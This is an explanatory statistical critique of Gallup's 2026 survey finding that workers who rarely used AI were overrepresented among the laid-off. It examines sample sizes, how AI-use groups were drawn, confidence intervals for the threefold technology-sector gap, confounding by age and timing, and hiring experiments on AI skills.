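# Gallup's 2026 finding that workers who do not use AI are more likely to be laid off

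## What Gallup asked and what it found

In June 2026 Gallup, an American polling and consulting company, reported that laid-off workers were less likely than employed people to have used artificial intelligence (AI) at work. The gap was widest in the technology industry, where workers who used AI less than once a month were three times as likely to be out of work because of a layoff as those who used it at least monthly. A layoff is a job loss caused by staff cuts, not by dismissal for cause or resignation.

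The finding takes up a few paragraphs of *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, an article by Mary Page James and Ryan Pendell that Gallup published on 18 June 2026. The article mainly tracks how many Americans see their own employer cutting staff. About 21% did in the first quarter of 2026. That share had nearly tripled between the second quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, and has since levelled off. Another 34% saw their employer hiring and expanding, and 45% saw no change. The article then covers people who had already lost their jobs, including which industries they came from, what reason they gave for the layoff (1% named AI or automation as the primary cause), and how often they had used AI.

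### The survey

Gallup surveyed 23,717 U.S. employees from 4 to 19 February 2026, according to Andy Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, an earlier Gallup article on the same survey. All of them belong to the Gallup Panel, a standing pool of people who answer Gallup's questionnaires. According to the methods statement in *Artificial Intelligence*, Gallup's running page of workplace AI figures, Gallup recruits panel members by random sampling, so people cannot sign themselves up. Members complete the questionnaires online. Gallup then weights the answers to match the adult population on gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region, using targets from the government's Current Population Survey.

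This is a sound design for a national poll, and much better than the opt-in web surveys behind many claims about AI at work. Its one weakness for this topic is that the weights do not cover industry, occupation or ease with technology. If people who readily answer web surveys also use AI more than average, Gallup's figures for AI use would be somewhat too high. That would distort the comparison between employed and laid-off people only if the overestimate were larger in one group than the other.

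For the layoff analysis, Gallup also asked unemployed adults whether they were out of work because of a layoff. Of these, 660 said yes, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don’t embrace AI face triple the layoff risk*, which reprints Bloomberg's report. Bloomberg includes the 660 among more than 23,000 workers, but they are probably additional to the 23,717, since both Kemp and Axios' *Here's who's leading AI adoption in the workplace* describe that larger group as employed.

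Every comparison is therefore between a large sample of employed workers and a small sample of laid-off workers. Axios gives a margin of error of ±0.9 percentage points for the employed sample. The laid-off group is about 36 times smaller, and sampling error grows with the square root of that ratio, so a rough estimate of its margin is ±5 points or a little more. That is small enough to detect a 12-point gap among all laid-off workers, but estimates for laid-off workers in individual industries are much less precise.

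James and Pendell write that 6% of unemployed adults were unemployed because of a layoff, a figure that HR Dive, a trade publication for personnel managers, repeated without comment. Gallup seems to count everyone without a job as unemployed, including retired people, students and those at home with children. If 660 people are 6% of a group, the group has about 11,000 members, nearly half as many as the employed sample, and no plausible unemployment rate would produce that many job seekers. (This calculation is also a reconstruction, and it ignores the weighting.) Official statistics count only people who are looking for work or awaiting recall as unemployed, so the 6% is not comparable with them.

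### How Gallup sorted workers by AI use

The survey asked employed people how often they use AI in their role. The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026) lists the seven possible answers, which run from daily to never. The five in between are a few times per week, per month or per year, once a year, and less often than that. People who had been laid off recalled how often they had used AI in the job they lost. Fox Business' *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* refers to their use of AI "in their prior role", and BeInCrypto's *AI Holdouts in Tech Face 3 Times Higher Layoff Odds, Gallup Finds* reports that Gallup asked how often people "use/used" AI at work.

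James and Pendell combine the seven answers in two different ways, one for the workforce as a whole and one for the technology industry.

| Answer | Group in the whole-workforce comparison | Group in the technology comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Daily, or a few times a week | Frequent AI user | At least monthly |
| A few times a month | Infrequent AI user | At least monthly |
| A few times a year | Infrequent AI user | Less than monthly |
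| Once a year, less than once a year, or never | AI non-user | Less than monthly |

A programmer who used a chatbot three or four times a year counts as an infrequent AI user in the first comparison, but in the second is grouped with people who have never used AI.

The "non-user" group also includes people who used AI once a year or less often. The published percentages are therefore not limited to people who never used AI, despite Gallup's heading, "Workers Who Never Used AI Were More Likely to Be Laid Off". The grouping is reasonable, since someone who tried a chatbot one afternoon and then dropped it has hardly formed a habit.

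These questions measure only how often workers use AI, not how much of their work it does or how well they use it. Fortune (2026), in a report on the same February survey, quoted Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator in Maryland who uses AI weekly for mundane tasks but still makes her own PowerPoint slides. Gallup's scale has no "once a week" option, so someone like her would have to choose either "a few times a week", which counts as frequent use, or "a few times a month", which counts as infrequent use.

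### AI use among employed and laid-off workers

James and Pendell's text gives the shares of non-users and frequent users, and Fox Business adds the group in between.

| | AI non-users | Infrequent AI users | Frequent AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently employed | 50% | 22% | 28% |
| Out of work because of a layoff | 62% | 16% | 22% |

The share of people who do not use AI is 12 percentage points higher among the laid-off than among the employed. James and Pendell call the difference in frequent use, 28% versus 22%, statistically significant, meaning it is unlikely to result from sampling chance alone.

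The table's middle column, which covers infrequent users, received almost no attention. Their share is 6 points lower among laid-off workers, the same gap as for frequent users. If job security rose with each increase in AI use, the gap should be larger for frequent users. In these figures, the difference is between people who hardly ever use AI and everyone else, and daily use is associated with no visible advantage over use a few times a year. More than one in five of the people who lost their jobs had been using AI at least a few times a week.

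The table's figures for employed workers are already out of date. By August 2026, according to Gallup, 32% of employees were frequent users and 53% used AI at least a few times a year, which leaves 47% as non-users. Repeating the comparison with newer data would therefore compare laid-off workers with a workforce that uses AI more.

### The technology industry

The threefold gap reported in the news is among technology workers. Those who used AI at least monthly had a predicted probability of being laid off of about 6%, compared with 18% for those who used it less often. According to The Spokesman-Review, Gallup calculated such probabilities by fitting a statistical model to the answers of employed and displaced workers. The model estimates how AI use, industry and other factors are associated with job loss. A predicted probability is the model's estimate of the chance that a particular type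 of person is laid off, with the other listed factors held fixed.

When Gallup surveyed them in February, respondents either had a job or were out of work because of a layoff. The 18% is the model's estimate of how likely a given type of worker was to be in the laid-off group at that time. It is not a forecast or a yearly rate.

James and Pendell also compared technology workers who use AI frequently with all other technology workers, and report the same pattern. This makes it less likely that the gap is an accident of where Gallup drew the line between groups. The sample is still small, though. Technology workers made up 13% of the 660 laid-off respondents, or about 86 people. That count is reconstructed from the percentage, and weighting could shift it, but the article's most quoted result seems to rest on fewer than a hundred laid-off respondents, divided between two groups.

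The association is weaker outside technology. NDTV's *Tech Workers Who Don’t Use AI Regularly Face Triple The Layoff Risk* gives the layoff risk in "other sectors" as 5% for workers who do not take up AI and 3% for those who do. Other coverage gives the same two figures for all industries combined. James and Pendell mention only a weaker pattern "across the rest of the workforce", which does not show which version is right. Technology workers are 6% of the employed, so including them would change the totals only slightly. Either way, the gap is about two percentage points for the great majority of American workers.

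### Who else was overrepresented

Besides AI use, laid-off workers differed from currently employed workers in industry and work location. Technology workers made up 13% of the laid-off, compared with 6% of the employed, and fully remote workers made up 25% of the laid-off, compared with 13% of the employed. James and Pendell infer that both groups face higher layoff rates.

Most other differences were small. Hybrid workers were 28% of the laid-off and 26% of the employed. People who worked on site in jobs that could be done remotely were 27% of the laid-off and 31% of the employed. James and Pendell treat both pairs as statistically equivalent. Managers were 11% of the laid-off and 9% of the workforce, also too close to distinguish statistically, and people in technical or professional positions were 37% of both groups.

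In August 2026, 44% of technology workers used AI daily, the highest share of any industry that Gallup tracks. The industry also had twice its proportional share of the layoffs, which should have raised AI use among laid-off workers. Their use was still lower, so the mix of industries cannot easily explain the gap and may even hide part of it.

### What Gallup adjusted for

James and Pendell write that the pattern holds after accounting for age, education, type of industry and time since the layoff. Accounting for age, for instance, means checking whether laid-off workers used AI less than employed workers of similar age. Without that step, a difference between younger and older workers could be mistaken for a difference between AI users and non-users.

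Time since the layoff is on the list because AI use at work has been rising fast. Of the laid-off people in the survey, 80% had lost their jobs within the past year and 91% within the past two. According to The Common Sense, the share of employees who use AI at all rose by 13 percentage points between the second quarters of 2024 and 2025. Someone who lost a job in early 2025 was remembering a workplace where fewer people used AI, and could look behind by 2026 standards despite having been typical at the time. Some correction is clearly necessary, but employed people have no time since layoff to put into a model, and James and Pendell do not explain how they dealt with that.

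The list does not include occupation, seniority, years with the employer, job performance, or the size and finances of the company. "Technology industry" describes an employer's business, so it covers a recruiter, an office manager and a machine-learning engineer at the same software company.

### How Gallup read the result

James and Pendell conclude that non-users "appear to have been more vulnerable in the job market", and that people who use AI at least monthly appear better protected from layoffs. They call this the clearest AI-related finding in the data, clearer than any sign that AI is eliminating jobs outright. They suggest that managers treat employees' AI use as one indicator of how prepared a workforce is for change.

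James and Pendell also state the main caveat, that the gap may reflect differences in skills, the type of role, or other factors Gallup did not measure. If any of those explains the gap, "insulated" is the wrong word, because it implies that using AI protected workers. They hedge nearly every sentence of this kind with "appear" or "suggests", and they never claim to have shown that using AI saves jobs. Still, "vulnerable", "insulated" and "faced greater risk" all tend to imply cause and effect, and the caveat appears only in the closing advice to leaders, well after the numbers.

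Gallup sells help with AI adoption, so it gains when managers worry about employees who have not adopted AI. The article ends by urging employers to measure AI adoption across their workforce, then points them to Gallup's help with spotting barriers and planning a strategy, its tracker of workplace AI use, and a product called Gallup AI. This commercial interest does not give a reason to doubt the percentages, but it is a reason to read the recommendation separately from the data.

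### How the press reported it

Most outlets led with the figure for technology workers and left out Gallup's caveats. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk* (2026) appeared on the same day as Gallup's article. Gallup had compared people who had already lost their jobs with people who had not, but the word "face" turns that comparison into a prediction about people who are still employed. Others went further. HRD's *Workers who skip AI tools are paying for it with their jobs* presents the association as a penalty and advises HR departments to find out which teams include non-users. LatestLY's *Are You at Risk?* addresses the reader directly.

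Some news reports got details of the finding wrong. The People Matters headline, *Tech and remote workers who don't use AI face triple the layoff risk*, extends the threefold figure to remote workers, for whom Gallup reported no such comparison. Gallup found that remote workers' share of the laid-off was about double their share of the employed, counting AI users and non-users together. LatestLY said Gallup had adjusted for "industry experience", but Gallup adjusted for type of industry. Adjusting for experience would have given much more confidence in the result. Fox Business put people who use AI "on a monthly basis" in the high-risk group, although Gallup counted them in the lower-risk group.

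A few accounts were more careful. HR Dive opened with the timing of the layoffs and the shares of technology and remote workers, and discussed AI use later. NDTV reported sceptics' reply that early AI users may simply be more adaptable and engaged employees, in jobs that were already safer. Bloomberg's report had an alarming headline but quoted Jim Harter, Gallup's chief scientist for workplace management, who treats AI's role in decisions about job cuts as an open question.

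## What the percentages say about risk

Gallup found that 62% of laid-off workers had been AI non-users, compared with 50% of employed workers. These percentages describe the make-up of each group. They don't measure the chance that a non-user is out of work because of a layoff, which is what a worker or manager would want to know.

If AI use had nothing to do with layoffs, about half of laid-off workers would be non-users, because half of employed workers are. The 62% share of non-users among laid-off workers is therefore informative only to the extent that it exceeds 50%. Dividing 62 by 50 gives 1.24, but this understates the gap between non-users and users because it compares non-users with the average worker, and half of all workers are non-users.

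### From shares to risk

Bayes' rule, a basic formula of probability theory, turns a statement about laid-off workers into one about non-users:

P(laid off | non-user) = P(non-user | laid off) × P(laid off) / P(non-user)

The vertical bar means "given that". The first term on the right is Gallup's 62%. The second is the laid-off share of the whole sample, which is 660 out of 24,377 people (the 660 plus 23,717 employed), or 2.7%. The third is the non-users' share of the whole sample, which is 50.3%, close to the employed workers' 50% because so few people in the sample were laid off. Multiplying 0.62 by 0.027 and dividing by 0.503 gives 0.033, so about 3.3% of non-users were out of work because of a layoff.

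Converting the percentages to head counts gives the same answer. The table applies the percentages from James and Pendell, and from Fox Business for infrequent users, to the two sample sizes. All its counts and shares are reconstructions that Gallup did not publish.

| Group | Laid off | Employed | Laid-off share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI non-users | 409 | 11,858 | 3.3% |
| Infrequent AI users | 106 | 5,218 | 2.0% |
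| Frequent AI users | 145 | 6,641 | 2.1% |
| All users together | 251 | 11,859 | 2.1% |

When Gallup ran the survey, about 33 of every 1,000 non-users were out of work because of a layoff, compared with about 21 of every 1,000 users overall. The share was therefore about 1.6 times as high among non-users. More than 960 of every 1,000 non-users still had a job.

Almost all the sampling error in the ratio comes from the small laid-off group. Weighting, which counts some respondents more than others, increases that error. *'I don't need help'* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press story on the same survey, gives a margin of ±0.9 percentage points for the 23,717 employees. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about ±0.64, which implies that weighting roughly doubled the variance (the square of the standard error). If the same is true of the laid-off group, for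 which no margin seems to be available, the 95% interval for the ratio of 1.6 runs from about 1.3 to 2.0. Without the doubling it would be about 1.4 to 1.9. Both intervals are above 1, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap in the workforce as a whole.

### No steady fall in risk with more use

The laid-off shares show the same pattern as Gallup's percentages. Workers who use AI fare better than those who don't, but frequent users fare slightly worse than infrequent ones. This pattern could mean that AI protects workers by making them more productive, but it fits at least as well with the idea that non-users tend to have certain kinds of jobs or employers.

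This result is inconclusive because of sampling error and the mix of industries. With the variance doubled as before, the laid-off share of frequent users could be anywhere from about a quarter below that of infrequent users to about half above it, so the data could miss a modest benefit from heavier use. Kemp reports in *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* that 57% of technology employees were frequent AI users at the end of 2025. That would make technology workers about 12% of all frequent users, twice their share of the workforce. Since technology also had more than its share of layoffs, it raises the overall laid-off share of frequent users and could hide some advantage of frequent use within each industry.

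James and Pendell's second comparison in technology, between frequent users and everyone else, is not enough to show that the laid-off share falls as AI use increases. "Everyone else" combines infrequent users with non-users, so a high laid-off share among non-users is enough to produce a gap. In the whole workforce, the same comparison gives a laid-off share of 2.1% for frequent users and 2.9% for everyone else, a ratio of about 1.4, even though frequent users do no better than infrequent ones.

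The second comparison therefore cannot show whether daily AI use is linked to lower layoff risk than occasional use. Neither can the statistically significant difference in frequent use between employed and laid-off workers, because that test also compares frequent users with a group made up mostly of non-users. In the technology industry, layoff risk may well fall as AI use increases, but checking this would require separate figures for the industry's non-users, infrequent users and frequent users.

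### The levels in technology do not add up

The published figures for technology workers, 18% for those who use AI less than monthly and 6% for the rest, are already probabilities of being laid off, so they need no conversion. But they are hard to reconcile with Gallup's other numbers.

The sample includes about 86 laid-off technology workers and about 1,423 employed ones, who make up 6% of the employed sample. The raw laid-off share for the industry is therefore 5.7%. But every technology worker belongs to one of the two groups, so the industry's average must lie between 6% and 18%, and the raw share is below that range.

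Rounding explains only a little of this. The industry's 13% share of the laid-off could be anything from 12.5% to 13.5%, and its 6% share of the employed anything from 5.5% to 6.5%, so the raw share of technology workers who were laid off is between about 5.1% and 6.4%. An average that low would require nearly every technology worker to use AI at least monthly. According to Kemp, only 77% of technology employees used AI at least a few times a year in the fourth quarter of 2025, so the other 23% were less-than-monthly users. Another 20% used it either a few times a month or a few times a year, and Kemp does not separate the two. Less-than-monthly users were therefore between 23% and 43% of the industry's employees. With that mix, layoff rates of 18% for less-than-monthly users and 6% for the rest would average about 9% to 11%. Among some 1,500 technology workers, that would mean 130 to 170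 laid-off people, but the survey seems to have had 86.

Outside technology, both percentages in NDTV's report, 5% and 3%, are also higher than the raw share of workers laid off, which is about 2.5%.

Weighting could have raised all the levels at once. The 660 and the 23,717 are counts of respondents, and if Gallup gave each laid-off respondent more weight than each employed one, every laid-off share would rise. This would be a sensible correction if laid-off people were less likely to answer the survey. Weighting them about 1.7 times as heavily would bring the figures roughly into line, both inside and outside technology. The levels could also depend on whom the model's predictions are for, since the predicted probability for one chosen type of worker can differ a good deal from the average over all workers. Gallup might also have fitted the model to only part of the employed sample.

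James and Pendell do not say which of these applies. Gallup's fullest methods statement relevant to this survey, the one for its workplace AI figures, covers neither the laid-off group nor the layoff model.

The ratio is safer to use than the levels, because most of these explanations would leave it nearly unchanged. Suppose less-than-monthly users were 23% of employed technology workers, the low end of the range. For a ratio of 3, about 42 of the 86 laid-off technology workers would have to be less-than-monthly users and 44 would have to be more frequent users. The raw laid-off shares would then be 11.4% for the less-than-monthly users and 3.9% for the others. Counting each laid-off person 1.7 times raises these shares to about 18% and 6%, very close to the published figures, but lowers the ratio only from 2.9 to 2.8. The published levels and the raw counts can therefore both be right, though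 this example does not show that Gallup weighted its data in that way.

The ratio would be less accurate if the distortion differed by AI use, for example if laid-off people who had never used AI were especially likely or unlikely to take part in the survey. No published data can be used to check whether this happened.

A manager who multiplies the number of infrequent AI users in a software company by 18% is relying on the weakest part of the result. Based on the raw counts, the figure for people who use AI less than monthly would be between 9% and 11%, depending on how many of them there are.

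### How uncertain the threefold ratio is

James and Pendell's text gives no margin of error for the ratio of 3, but one can be estimated from the reconstructed split of 42 to 44.

Statisticians usually calculate the uncertainty of a ratio on a logarithmic scale. Because the employed sample is very large, the standard error of the logarithm is approximately the square root of (1/42 + 1/44), or 0.216. Multiplying by 1.96, the usual factor for a 95% interval, gives 0.42, which is equivalent to dividing and multiplying the ratio by about 1.53. The interval therefore runs from about 2.0 to 4.6. If weighting doubles the variance, it widens to between 1.7 and 5.5.

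This estimate makes several assumptions:

- the 86 is correct, although it comes from a rounded percentage that Gallup had probably weighted
- the split is 42 to 44, which uses the lowest possible number of less-than-monthly users from a survey one quarter earlier
- weighting affects laid-off respondents about as much as it affects employees
- adjusting for other factors does not add to the error, though it usually adds a little.

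The split affects the interval less than one might expect. If 43% of employed technology workers used AI less than monthly, the other end of the range, a ratio of 3 would require about 61 laid-off people in that group and 25 in the other. The interval would be about 1.9 to 4.8, or 1.6 to 5.8 if the variance were doubled.

All these intervals are well above 1, the ratio that would mean no difference. The gap in technology is therefore probably more than sampling chance, but the true ratio behind "three times" could easily be less than two or more than four. The estimate is also sensitive to a few people's answers. If ten of the 42 had ticked "a few times a month" instead of "a few times a year", the ratio would have been 1.9.

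James and Pendell also write that the pattern is stronger in technology than elsewhere, and this is a weaker result than the gap itself. NDTV's figures of 5% and 3% give a ratio of about 1.7 outside technology, so the ratio in technology is about 1.8 times as large. A rough 95% interval for that comparison is 1.1 to 2.9 with simple sampling, and 0.9 to 3.5 if the variance is doubled. The second interval includes 1, so it is possible that technology workers who avoid AI are at no greater relative disadvantage than people who avoid it in other industries. (This too is a reconstruction, and a loose one, since rounding alone could put the ratio outside technology anywhere between 1.3 and 2.2.)

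Intervals of this kind do not account for choices made after seeing the data. James and Pendell do not explain why they drew the line in a different place for technology than for the whole workforce. If an analyst tries several dividing lines and reports the most striking one, the gap will tend to look larger than it is. There is no sign that this happened, and the second dividing line in technology gives some reassurance, though less than it would if they had published its ratio.

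### What it means to account for age or education

An invented example shows how much adjusting for age, one of the factors on Gallup's list, can change the result. In it, half of 2,000 workers are under 50. The older workers use AI less and lose their jobs more often, but using AI does not itself affect job loss.

| Invented example | AI users laid off | Non-users laid off |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 16 of 800 (2%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
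| 50 and over | 12 of 200 (6%) | 48 of 800 (6%) |
| All ages | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) | 52 of 1,000 (5.2%) |

Within each age group, users and non-users have the same risk of being laid off. The risk in the bottom row is almost twice as high for non-users only because most of them are older.

Splitting people up like this soon runs out of data. Three age bands, three levels of education and two levels of AI use make 18 cells, and 86 laid-off technology workers would leave fewer than five in each. Analysts therefore tend to use a regression model, which estimates the role of every factor at once. The Spokesman-Review mentions only "a statistical model". For an outcome with two possible values, such as employed or laid off, the standard choice is logistic regression:

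log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × (low AI use) + c × (age) + d × (education) + …

In this formula, p is the probability that a person is in the laid-off group, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. A computer picks the values of a, b, c and d that make the predicted probabilities best fit the actual outcomes. The number b measures how much the odds differ between low and regular AI users who are alike in age, education and the formula's other variables. Putting a worker's details into the fitted formula gives a predicted probability like Gallup's 6% or 18%.

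The basic formula assumes that a given difference in age changes the odds of being laid off by the same proportion for everybody, whether they are programmers or nurses, so the whole sample can be used to estimate how age relates to layoffs. It also assumes that low AI use changes the odds by the same proportion in every industry. Gallup's figures do not follow that pattern. Going from 6% to 18% multiplies the odds by about 3.4, while going from 3% to 5% multiplies them by about 1.7. Gallup must therefore have added a term that lets the role of AI use vary by industry, or fitted a separate model for technology. Either choice is reasonable, but it means the technology estimate is based mostly on those 86 or so laid-off people and very little on the other 574.

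It is also unclear how much adjustment the threefold figure includes. James and Pendell list the factors they adjusted for alongside the comparison across the whole workforce, but introduce the technology result separately, as a look at layoff rates "by both workers' industry and AI use". If the model behind that result contained only those two factors, the 18% and 6% would be weighted shares, with no correction for age or education. Adjusting for industry makes no difference within technology, since everyone in the comparison works in the same industry.

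James and Pendell's statement that the pattern "holds" after adjustment is vague too. It could mean that the gap stayed the same size, or that it shrank but remained statistically significant. If the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.3, the pattern would hold in the second sense, but about half of the excess risk would have disappeared.

To check the adjustment, a reader would need to see:

- the number of laid-off and employed respondents at each level of AI use, before weighting, for technology and for other industries
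- the type of model, every factor in it, and how Gallup handled time since layoff for people who had not been laid off
- the ratio before and after adjustment, with a margin of error for each
- whether the model used weights, and what kind of worker the predicted probabilities describe.

The ratios before and after accounting for age and education would be the most useful of these. If the adjustment barely changed the gap, those two factors explain little of it. If it cut the gap substantially, better measures of those factors, or of related ones such as a person's exact job, might cut it further.

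## What a survey of people still out of work can show

Gallup's laid-off group consists of people who were still out of work in February 2026. Someone who lost a job in June 2025 and started another in October counted as employed and answered the AI question about the new job. Gallup therefore measured a laid-off share, the percentage of a group that is out of work on a particular date because of a layoff. A worker who wants to know whether using AI protects their job would need the layoff rate, the percentage of a group's employed workers who are laid off in a given month.

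Most people who lose a job find another. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) covers 3.3 million Americans who lost a job between 2023 and 2025 after holding it for at least three years. By January 2026, 66.1% of them were working again, 18.3% were unemployed, and 15.7% had left the labour force. Gallup looked for laid-off people only among those without a job, so it would have missed the two-thirds of this group who were working again.

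### Layoff rates and time out of work

Suppose 1,000 people work in an industry, 10 of them lose their jobs each month, and each takes 6 months to find another. At any moment about 60 people will be out of work, the last 6 months' worth of layoffs. As long as conditions stay steady, the general rule is:

laid-off people per employed worker = monthly layoff rate × average months out of work

A threefold gap between AI users and non-users can therefore arise in several ways, as these invented figures show.

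| Group | Monthly layoff rate | Average months out of work | Laid-off people per employed worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users | 1% | 6 | 0.06 |
| Non-users who lose jobs more often and search longer | 1.5% | 12 | 0.18 |
| Non-users who lose jobs equally often but search longer | 1% | 18 | 0.18 |
| Non-users who lose jobs more often but search equally long | 3% | 6 | 0.18 |

A survey taken on a single date cannot distinguish between the last three rows, even though non-users lose their jobs three times as often as users in one row and equally often in another.

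A layoff rate of 1% a month is realistic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) puts layoffs and discharges at 1.6 million in January 2026, or about 1% of payroll jobs. This count includes people fired for cause, so the rate for staff cuts alone is somewhat lower. Gallup's sample had about 2.8 laid-off people for every 100 employed. At 1% a month, this ratio implies an average of just under three months out of work.

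A survey of laid-off people who are still out of work overrepresents those who have trouble finding a job, whatever the reason, because they stay in that group longer. Someone who is out of work for a year is twelve times as likely to be in the group on a given day as someone who is out for a month.

The same problem affects James and Pendell's inference that technology workers and fully remote workers, who are overrepresented among the laid-off, face higher layoff rates. These workers may instead take longer to find new jobs. For example, a programmer who will accept only another remote position has fewer vacancies to choose from.

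### Who counts as unemployed

Gallup found that 6% of "unemployed adults" had been laid off, but this group seems to include everyone without a job. The official count of the unemployed is much narrower, and people who lost a job or finished a temporary one usually make up roughly half of it.

Gallup's broad definition has the advantage of including laid-off people who have stopped looking for work, whom an official count of the unemployed would leave out. Of the long-tenured workers in the Bureau's figures who had lost a job and were not working, 46% were outside the labour force.

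But it also means some people may never leave the laid-off group. A 63-year-old who lost a job in 2023, searched for a few months and then gave up might still tell Gallup they aren't working because of a layoff. If people like this rarely used AI in their last job, they raise the share of non-users among the laid-off for years, even if employers ignored AI use when choosing whom to lay off. James and Pendell do not report how many of the 660 were still looking for work.

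### Whether AI skills speed up rehiring

If AI users find new jobs faster, non-users will make up a larger share of the people still out of work than of everyone who was laid off. The best evidence on whether they do comes from experiments in which researchers vary the information about AI in job applications, but the results conflict.

*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026) reports the most recent of these experiments, run in August and September 2025. The researchers showed pairs of invented CVs to 1,725 people with hiring experience, most of them in Britain and the United States, and asked which candidate they would rather interview. Across 22,195 choices, AI skills raised a candidate's chance of selection by about 8 to 15 percentage points. Software engineers with AI skills were chosen between 60% and 72% of the time, depending on whether they only listed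 the skills or also had a certificate, compared with the 50% expected if recruiters had no preference. Office assistants gained less, and graphic designers who only listed AI skills gained almost nothing.

Recruiters who often used AI favoured candidates with AI skills much more strongly than other recruiters did. If recruiters in the technology industry use AI as much as their colleagues do, these candidates' advantage in being rehired should be greatest in that industry, where Gallup found its largest gap.

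These choices had no consequences, though, and the candidates were alike in most other ways, so a small preference could decide the outcome. Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025) ran a tougher test in *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*. They sent 1,185 applications to real vacancies in the United Kingdom, adding AI qualifications at random. About 9% of the applications with AI qualifications led to an interview invitation, compared with 7% of those without. The difference was not statistically significant, although the experiment found some positive effects in engineering and marketing. It was too small to reliably detect an overall difference of less than about four percentage points, so it could have missed a useful advantage.

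Firpo and colleagues also showed their CVs to 771 people with hiring experience, who expected the versions with AI skills to receive more invitations. Real employers gave those versions few or no extra invitations. This is a reason to discount the results of Stephany and colleagues, who relied on what recruiters said they would do. But Firpo and colleagues sent their applications in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and listed skills such as machine learning. Employers in 2026 may care more about everyday use of AI tools.

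Drydakis (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Capital and Employment Prospects*, found a far larger effect. Between August and December 2022, his team applied for entry-level business jobs at 1,338 firms in England on behalf of real economics graduates. Each firm received two closely matched applications, one from a graduate who had taken a module on AI in business and the other from a graduate who had taken a similar module without AI. According to IZA, the research institute that published the paper, the chance of an interview was 22.7 percentage points higher for the graduates with AI training. That difference is larger than the overall interview rate in the experiment by Firpo and colleagues. Only four graduates took part, so any other difference between the paired CVs would have recurred in hundreds of applications.

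AI can also help people search for work. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found that access to an AI tool for writing cover letters on a large online labour platform raised the rate at which employers responded. After the platform introduced the tool, the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job post and the chance of a response fell by 51%, which suggests that employers began to give less weight to well-tailored letters. People who had used AI at work may have been quicker to use such tools, but that advantage would shrink as everyone adopted them.

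None of these researchers measured how long laid-off Americans took to find work, and not every interview leads to a job. But their results give a rough idea of how much of Gallup's gap faster rehiring could explain. If AI skills raise the chance of finding a job in any given month by a fifth, as the 9% and 7% would suggest, a six-month search would shrink to five months. Non-users would then be out of work 1.2 times as long as users, which would account for part of the 1.6-fold gap in the workforce as a whole. For faster rehiring alone to produce the threefold gap in technology, non-users would have to search three times as long. In the experiment by Stephany and colleagues, software engineers with AI skills were chosen about 1.5 to 2.5 times as often as their rivals, and real hiring decisions probably depend less on AI skills than those choices did. Faster rehiring is therefore unlikely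 to explain the whole gap in technology.

### AI use rose while people were losing their jobs

Timing is probably a bigger problem for the comparison across the whole workforce. Fewer people used AI when many of the laid-off workers lost their jobs, so the laid-off group would have contained a larger share of non-users than the current workforce even if employers had laid people off at random.

Gallup's surveys show how fast AI use rose. In this table, "any use" means using AI at least a few times a year, so anyone who uses it less often or never counts as a non-user.

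| Survey | Any use | Frequent use | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2023 | 21% | 11% | 79% |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 27% | 12% | 73% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 40% | 19% | 60% |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 55% |
| October–November 2025 | 46% | 26% | 54% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 50% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52% | 30% | 48% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 47% |

The figures for 2023 and the second quarter of 2025 come from Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years*, and those for 2024 come from Axios' *The jobs where people are using AI the most* (2025). The figures for August 2025 come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, and those for the second quarter of 2026 come from Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*. The last column is 100% minus any use.

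These readings let us estimate what share of laid-off people would have been non-users if employers had chosen whom to lay off at random. The calculation groups laid-off people by when they lost their jobs, multiplies each group's share of the total by the average share of non-users among employees at the time, and adds the results.

| When the person lost the job | Share of the laid-off | Non-users among employees at the time | Contribution to the total |
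|---|---|---|---|
| Within the past year | 80% | 56% | 45 points |
| One to two years earlier | 11% | 70% | 8 points |
| More than two years earlier | 9% | 79% | 7 points |
| All | 100% | | 60% |

So if layoffs had been random, about 60% of the people laid off would have been non-users, compared with the 62% that Gallup found. By this reconstruction, timing alone could account for about 10 points of the 12-point gap in non-use between laid-off and employed workers.

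The estimate assumes that AI use rose steadily between the second quarters of 2024 and 2025, because the table has no reading in between. This seems reasonable, because WCBM's *AI use on the job rising, but fast adoption faces speed bumps* gives 26% for private-sector employees in early 2024 and 37% in early 2025, almost exactly what a steady rise implies for all employees. For people laid off more than two years ago, the calculation uses the figure from mid-2023. It also spreads the layoffs evenly within each period, but recent ones are probably overrepresented because many people laid off earlier have found new jobs. Allowing for that lowers the estimate to between 58% and 59%.

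The technology industry requires a larger correction because it had twice its proportional share of the laid-off. Its workers use AI more than most, so a lottery that matched the actual mix of industries would have selected fewer non-users. If about 27% of technology workers were non-users when they lost their jobs, this lowers the estimate by another two or three points. Depending on the assumptions, non-users would have made up between 56% and 60% of those selected by lottery, which leaves 2 to 6 of the 12 points unexplained. The margin of error for the laid-off group is about 5 points.

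The same calculation gives an even more striking result for frequent users.

| | Employed, February 2026 | Expected from a lottery | Laid-off people in Gallup's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI non-users | 50% | 56–60% | 62% |
| Infrequent AI users | 22% | about 20% | 16% |
| Frequent AI users | 28% | 21–24% | 22% |

The gap in frequent use that James and Pendell call statistically significant largely disappears. If layoffs had been random, about the same 22% of laid-off workers would have been frequent users, because frequent use more than doubled between mid-2024 and February 2026. The remaining gap is a shortage of infrequent users among the laid-off, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that using AI regularly protects people from layoffs.

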